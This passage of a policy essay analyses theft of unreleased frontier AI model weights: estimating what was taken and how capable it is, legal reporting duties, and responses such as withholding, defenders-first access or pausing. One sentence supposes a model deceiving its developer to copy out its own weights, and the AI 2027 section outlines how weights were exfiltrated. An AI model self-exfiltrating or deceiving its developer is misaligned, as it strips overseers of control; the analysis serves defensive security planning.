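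| Can the thief run it? | Whether the code went too, and what chips the thief has | The model may need code that exists only inside the company |

A checkpoint stolen a week after training has no record of public use to make up for weak tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR still agreed with the claim, partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

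### Establishing what left

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they catch a spy. They may be able to prove the loss of a few documents, but they also have to consider everything else the spy could have read. A developer can deal with this uncertainty by listing confirmed, possible and assumed losses separately.

A loss is confirmed if investigators find the file outside the company or have a record of the complete transfer. A loss is possible if an intruder could reach the file and the records do not rule out a copy. A loss is assumed if the company has no proof but decides to plan as if the thief has the file, because wrongly treating it as safe would be too dangerous. If an intruder reached ten models and the logs show the complete transfer of one but do not rule out copies of the others, the company has one confirmed loss and nine possible ones. It might assume the loss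 of the two most dangerous of the nine. The damage can remain in dispute even when the loss is confirmed, as it did in the W88 inquiry.

Logs can help narrow down what might have been stolen. Suppose an intruder was on a network for 30 days, according to its logs, and the network limits outgoing data to one megabit per second. The intruder could have taken at most 324 gigabytes, which is too little for a two-terabyte model at full size. If the intruder compressed the model 14-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, it would take up 143 gigabytes. The intruder could then have taken at most two such models and would have had to repair them afterwards.

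This works only if the company keeps complete logs and someone reads them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that the company's offline monitoring, which checks activity after the event, did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. thezvi notes that the tests Anthropic reviewed in July had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times before the company noticed. Anthropic could still reconstruct what had happened from its records, but the case also shows how long a company can overlook what its records contain.

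Skilled intruders may stay hidden for years, so a company that deletes its logs after a few months may never rule out a theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, warns that by the time a developer learns of an incident, information about it may be lost or overwritten. Signatories agree to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

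Hidden watermarks like those Brown and colleagues tested can identify which version was stolen, and therefore which system the thief probably entered, but only if investigators recover the stolen file. They help after someone posts the weights online or the police seize a server, but are of little use while an intelligence agency runs the model on its own machines.

### Estimating what the model can do

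The quickest estimate comes from the computing used in training, which the developer already knows. It is also one of the least reliable, because better methods let newer models achieve more with the same computing. Pretraining loss reflects some of this improvement. Kaplan writes that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking frontier models.

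However, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecast based on loss alone would have given GPT-4o and o3 the same score. Their actual scores differ by 22 points, or about 18 months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of 1.2 points a month. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet likewise gained ten points between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

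A developer can instead start from the nearest model it has tested and adjust for the extra training. This works well if the stolen model improves on earlier models at the usual rate. Anthropic measured Opus 4.7 at only about one point above the trend of its earlier models, but Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it. The trend would therefore have underestimated Mythos Preview by about five months of progress.

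Trends can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its own index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, so anyone extending the older trend would soon have underestimated the best scores. The starting point for a projection is uncertain too, as Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Since the thief took only a copy, the developer can test its own. It does not need to run every benchmark, because the method described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* can place a model on a common scale from any subset of them. In a simple version of such a method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

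1 / (1 + *e*^−*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. If *a*(*C* − *D*) rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, which a few badly written questions could hide. A benchmark on which the model already scores 98% therefore shows that the model is strong but not how strong.

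Many standard tests had reached this point by 2026. Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work by Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even unanimous answers could not have shown that the chance was small. Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's testing, concluded that the process was breaking down.

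A survey of employees after a theft would probably be less reliable, because hardly any of them would have spent much time with a new checkpoint. METR especially doubts that employees can judge the most a model could do when they have spent little time with it.

The results of urgent tests also depend on the developer's elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training it uses to bring out a model's abilities. A thief may be worse at elicitation, because the developer knows the model better. But a thief may also be better at it, because they can spend a year on one kind of attack while the developer has a week to check everything. Urgent tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but can't establish that it lacks one.

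To estimate how capable a thief could make the model, the developer can retrain its own copy as a thief might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result may still be an underestimate, because a thief can keep the weights until someone invents better training methods. If the stolen checkpoint was unfinished, the capabilities of the developer's finished version are a useful minimum estimate of what a skilled thief could achieve with it.

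### A worked example

Suppose a state-backed laboratory copies a checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning and can run it within weeks. The best public model scores 162 on an index like Anthropic's, and public models improve by 1.2 points a month. Urgent tests put the checkpoint at 160, with a range from 157 to 166. It may therefore be anywhere from four months behind the best public model to three months ahead of it.

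The developer also has to allow for six months of further training by the thief. The developer assumes this adds nothing in the low case, five points in the central case and ten points, the same gain as Claude Sonnet made, in the worst case. By then the best public model should score about 169.

| Case | Score now | Gain from training | Score in six months | Compared with the best public model then |
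|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 157 | 0 | 157 | Ten months behind |
| Central | 160 | 5 | 165 | Three and a half months behind |
| Worst | 166 | 10 | 176 | Nearly six months ahead |

The assessment should give the whole range and state the worst case, a lead of nearly six months, because readers who see only the central estimate could conclude that the theft hardly mattered.

The worst case is a judgement, so the actual damage could exceed it. If the checkpoint had reached the same score with little reinforcement learning, OpenAI's 22-point gain would be a better guide than Claude Sonnet's 10-point gain, and the thief's lead could reach almost 16 months. Finding out which version the thief took may therefore narrow the range more than another week of testing.

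Converting points into months is also rough. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has even units, so a one-point gain can mean more at one part of a scale than at another. A model can also have a special skill that its general score doesn't reflect, as Model 2 did. The developer should repeat the exercise for cyberattacks and biology. A stolen model could do serious harm in these areas even if it was behind public models overall, because the thief would have no filters or monitoring to avoid.

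If the loss is only possible, the developer should state its probability separately from its size. A 20% chance that a rival has gained six months averages out to about five weeks, but the developer would need a plan for the possible six-month loss, even if it could ignore a certain loss of five weeks.

### When developers must report a theft

Some legal deadlines would pass before an assessment like this was complete. California and New York laws also exclude most thefts in which nobody is hurt.

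| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
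| Must developers report a theft without injury? | Usually not | Usually not | Probably, if they have signed the code |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour reporting rule does not clearly cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because it applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger.

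A theft that injured no one could still qualify in other ways. If the stolen model, acting without human supervision, carried out a cyberattack that did more than $1 billion of damage, the developer would probably have to report it. A fall in the developer's own share price would not count towards that sum, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An incident in which a model deceived its developer to copy its own weights out might also qualify, if this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

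The law counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 still fall below it. Another forum user, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that Mythos and Fable exceed it. The law encourages reports for smaller models but does not require them. It is also unclear whether the reporting requirement covers an unfinished checkpoint of a larger model. If a thief copies a model halfway through a planned run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the stolen weights have received only 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations of training, which is below the threshold.

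New York uses the same threshold and injury condition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but its deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the deadline is 72 hours after a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay by waiting for proof. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

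The EU code lists exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and does not mention injury. Its definition of exfiltration covers access or transfer by the model itself or by any unauthorised person. Companies must report such a breach within five days of learning of their model's involvement, even if they only suspect it with reasonable likelihood. The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

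The case for reporting a theft that has caused no further harm is stronger than the case against. The code lists the theft of weights separately, which would be largely unnecessary if only the later harm counted. Signatories are also meant to interpret the code's terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. A company could still argue that such a theft is not reportable, because the code applies to "serious incidents" and the AI Act's definition of a term prevails where there is one. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a law firm's analysis, says that the code leaves the reporting criteria open.

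The code covers development before a model goes on the market, so a model is not exempt just because it is unreleased. The AI Act's recital on incidents, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, also refers to a model's "development or use". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

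The code also lets a company note in its initial report what it does not yet know, though the report should give the incident's dates, the chain of events and the model involved. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. It could therefore report a possible loss in the first week and add its estimate of the model's abilities later.

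The public might not hear of a theft even if the developer reported it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They plan to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

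## What a developer can do after its unreleased model is stolen

A developer can't get a stolen model back, but it can decide who else may use the model, how to train the next one, and whom to tell. It usually has to make these decisions before it knows exactly what the thief took.

The first task is to preserve evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends securing the logs, recording the model versions involved, and separating what people observed from how they explain it. The developer can get this evidence fastest, but it also has a reputation to protect.

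### The choices

| Option | Can the developer undo it? | Goes well with | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model generally | Partly. It can close accounts but not recall answers or published weights | Telling the public | Withholding, or a head start for defenders |
| Give it to defenders first | Partly. It can end their access | Security repairs, telling the government, a later release | Immediate general release |
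| Withhold it | Yes, though defenders can't recover the lost time | Security repairs, telling the government | Either kind of access |
| Speed up the successor | Mostly. It can slow down again | Any decision about the stolen model | A full pause |
| Pause to repair security | Yes | Any decision about the stolen model | Training the successor on the same systems |
| Tell the government or the public | No | Every other option | Hiding from the thief that the company knows |

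The thief can also take away some of these choices by posting the weights online. Withholding the model then no longer keeps it from anyone, and the developer can only help defenders catch up.

### Releasing the model or withholding it

The best argument for release is that withholding no longer affects the thief. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical analysis of decisions about publishing weights, in which withholding delays only actors who have no other way, such as theft, to get a comparable model. If an actor obtains a substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that a release would add for that actor.

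Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At the end of one year, a release would therefore have added 39% of the model's usefulness for those attackers and 50% for defenders. A thief who already has the model running gains almost nothing from a release, while defenders without a copy still gain 50%. But opportunistic criminals, who could neither steal nor build such a model, gain nearly 100%. After a theft, the case for release therefore depends mainly on whether the help to defenders outweighs the help to these criminals. Commey assumes these rates rather than measuring them, and finds that each of the four policies compared is best under some assumptions.

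A developer can limit misuse by selling filtered access instead of publishing the weights, but the filters also restrict defenders, as Fable 5's did in cybersecurity. A filtered release might therefore end a thief's advantage in research or business but not in hacking. It would also let other competitors distil the model, so a developer that had lost its lead to one rival could lose it to others too.

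The best argument for withholding the model is that the thief may be the only new user, since a state that stole it for its own purposes has good reason not to share it. Withholding also lets the developer choose another option later. The argument against withholding is that the attacker can test its main tool, while most of its potential victims cannot. Lohn (2026) made a related point in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, observing that China would have to steal Mythos Preview to learn what it could do.

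### The adaptation buffer

Withholding does the most good when people use the delay to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what AI will soon let attackers do, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner argues that nobody can stop a given AI ability from spreading forever, because it keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner says society should use the time before an ability spreads to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build better defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would let this preparation start earlier, and slower release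 would give it longer to continue. Delaney and Acharya apply the idea to internal models, which security firms could use to find and patch flaws before attackers have similar models.

Theft shortens the time defenders have to prepare for the thief, but not for other attackers. Suppose a model shows a dangerous ability in January and similar models will be widely available in December. If a thief copies the model in March and has it running in April, defenders have three months to prepare for the thief and 11 to prepare for ordinary criminals. If nobody notices the theft, defenders will plan as if they had until December.

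Toner warns that even an ordinary buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or the necessary changes are too hard. The idea also applies only to fixed dangers, such as the ability to attack a power grid. If a rival stole the model to speed up its own research, patching the world's software would not reduce the rival's gain.

### Giving defenders access first

Project Glasswing is the best available test of giving defenders access first, though it did not follow a theft. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and warned that defending the world's systems might take years.

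Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and expected checks to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It had reported 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 2% of the expected total. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

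These figures come from early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, when many patches were still to come. Companies that fix their own code also move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

A thief with the same model could look for the same flaws without having to fix any. Lohn points out that attackers can also study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it, and that AI makes this faster. Developers' lists of unpatched flaws are also targets. An intruder who stole such a list along with the weights could start attacking before the model was running.

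A programme for selected defenders also leaves most people out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in June, but estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders put their protections in place before the attacker gets the model and before general release. If defenders do this at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers get the model at a rate of *λ*, and general release follows after *τ* years, the chance of success is

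*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Suppose defenders need three months on average to patch their systems and general release follows after six. At Commey's baseline rate for attackers, the head start gives defenders a 74% chance of finishing in time. If a thief already has the weights and needs three months on average to run them, the chance falls to 49%, and if the thief needs one month, it falls to 25%. These figures understate the value of a late start, because each system defenders patch after the thief begins is still one fewer target.

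### Where the best choice changes

After the theft, a developer can withhold the model, give defenders access first, or release it generally. The choice depends largely on whether the thief can run the model soon and whether access helps defenders more than attackers. The following example illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose a thief who can run the model does 100 units of harm if nobody else has it, and attackers with similar models from elsewhere do another 20. Defenders-first access prevents 40% of this harm if access favours defenders and 20% if it favours attackers. Either way, it adds 5 units through leaks and misuse by partners. General release prevents 70% of the harm and adds 20 units of harm from new misuse if access favours defenders, but prevents 20% and adds 60 units if access favours attackers.

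| Situation | Harm if the developer withholds | Harm if defenders get it first | Harm after general release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief can run it, access favours defenders | 120 | 77 | 56 | General release |
| Thief can run it, access favours attackers | 120 | 101 | 156 | Defenders first |
| Thief can't run it, access favours defenders | 20 | 17 | 26 | Defenders first |
| Thief can't run it, access favours attackers | 20 | 21 | 76 | Withhold |

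If access to the model helps defenders more than attackers, general release becomes the best choice once the chance that the thief can run the model exceeds 30%. If access helps attackers more, general release is never the best choice, but giving defenders access first is better than withholding the model once that chance exceeds 5%.

The developer will seldom be sure whether access to the model favours attackers or defenders. Even if the thief is certainly running the model, general release is best only when the developer is more than 72% confident that access favours defenders. If all four situations are equally likely, giving defenders access first has the lowest expected harm, at 54 units, compared with 70 for withholding the model and 78.5 for general release.

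Slow patching further weakens the case for release. If slow patching halves the share of harm that access prevents when access favours defenders, the 30% threshold rises to 80%. Glasswing's early results suggest this is a realistic worry for open-source software.

Lohn judged in April 2026 that it was not yet clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. Attackers were mostly experimenting with it, while defenders were starting to struggle with the number of flaws it had found for them. A developer could hardly be 72% confident on such mixed evidence, which favours giving defenders access first. The case for general release is probably even weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

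### Speeding up the successor or repairing security

Developing a successor sooner may restore the developer's lead, but it does not stop the thief from using the stolen model. The case for this is strongest if the thief is short of chips. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and credits US export controls with limiting China's supply.

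If the thief has few chips and can improve the stolen model only half as fast as the developer can, the developer gains half a month of lead every month. From a level start, the developer is two months ahead after four months, without speeding up. If it first pauses for a month to repair its security, it takes six months in total to build the same lead. The fewer chips the thief has, the less urgently the developer needs to accelerate and the less it loses by pausing.

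The main objection to acceleration is that the successor may be stored on systems the intruder has already entered. Suppose that a second theft would wipe out the developer's lead. Otherwise, six months after the first theft, the developer would be three months ahead if it had not paused and two months ahead if it had paused for a month to repair those systems. If the repairs cut the chance of a second theft to 10%, the expected lead with the pause is 1.8 months. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a second theft without it is more than 40%.

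A developer that closes one route into its systems may still be vulnerable through others. yam News (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險* that Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for customers, discovered on 6 October that someone was using its internal credentials. The company contained the incident and told customers that it had detected no access to their models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at its cloud provider to enter its development machines. By 10 November, the company had confirmed that the attackers reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. The attackers did not steal a complete frontier model, but the case shows that a second breach can follow soon after the first.

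The argument against pausing work on the successor model is that the thief and other competitors keep working. If the developer has separate systems ready that the intruder never reached, it can avoid much of the delay by moving the successor to them.

A faster race also creates risks for everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is motivated by the belief that it would give a decisive military advantage. They argue that this belief also makes the race dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that automated AI research could advance too fast for governments to prepare defences, and that it makes stolen models more likely to spread catastrophic abilities. A developer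 that responds to a theft by automating more of its research could therefore shorten the next adaptation buffer.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a theft followed by acceleration. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps a model called Agent-2 in-house because it is dangerous and useful for research. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy it. About 25 servers each leak roughly 4% of the weights, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

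An AI monitor detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has isolated its main computing centre. OpenBrain continues its research and has a stronger model, Agent-3, by March. It releases a smaller version in July, mainly in response to American competitors. By August the Chinese developer has improved the stolen model but is advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mostly because it has too few chips.

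OpenBrain repairs its security, speeds up its research and tells the government, but the scenario includes no programme to give Agent-2 to defenders. The omission is plausible because the scenario's Defense Department sees the model as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and officials who want to exploit flaws in other countries' software have a reason not to help everyone fix them.

The episode shows how several responses might interact, but it is fiction, not evidence that acceleration works. The story depends on each of OpenBrain's servers being able to send out about a gigabyte per second. If total outbound traffic were limited to one megabit per second, stealing the three terabytes would take about nine months. In the scenario, OpenBrain also secures its weights well enough to satisfy officials within about three months, which seems optimistic for a company that spies have been infiltrating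 for years.

Critics have also questioned the scenario's pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the underlying models before publication and expected superhuman AI programmers to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked close to reality. But *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at AI Futures, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Slower progress would make a stolen model valuable for longer and leave more time for repairs.

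### Telling others and deciding in advance

Telling the government can help the developer choose a good response, because an intelligence agency is better placed to find out whether the thief can run the model. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that officials should know about powerful internal models before anyone steals them, because otherwise Chinese hackers could know more about these models than American leaders do. The main argument against telling the government is that the developer may lose control of the response, as OpenBrain does when the president orders cyberattacks.

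Public disclosure warns the many potential victims who aren't in any government or company programme. But it also alerts the thief and encourages other intruders to try the same company. The developer can reduce these risks by describing the threat and the necessary precautions before it explains how the thief got in. It should also distinguish confirmed losses from possible ones, so that it doesn't have to withdraw a reassurance later.

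After the government's interventions of June 2026, a developer may not be free to release its model generally or even to choose its own partners. The best case for government involvement is that the public bears much of the harm and the company has reason to play down its loss. However, critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan object that companies have no way to appeal. An order barring foreigners would also exclude many defenders, since the organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries.

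thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, argues that customer-by-customer approval delays releases without slowing development. The first few weeks cost little, in this view, because companies need that time for other work anyway. After a theft, however, each extra week would prolong the thief's exclusive use.

A developer could save much of this time by deciding beforehand how it would respond. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) discusses commitments to strengthen security once a model has a dangerous ability, and a developer could make a similar commitment for theft. If it could not rule out the theft of a model with critical cyber abilities, it would tell a named agency within a day, give preselected defenders access to the model within a week, and train the successor only on systems the intruder had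 not reached.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing plans for responding to security incidents do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for standard procedures that companies and regulators test in exercises. In the earlier example, defenders who needed three months had a 49% chance of finishing before a thief who also needed three months. If having contracts and trained staff ready cut the defenders' time to six weeks, their chance would rise to about 67%.

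A public promise to help defenders quickly might also deter some thieves, because it would reduce what they could do with the model. A promise of general release would be riskier, because someone who wanted the model released could steal it, or fake a theft, to make the developer release it.
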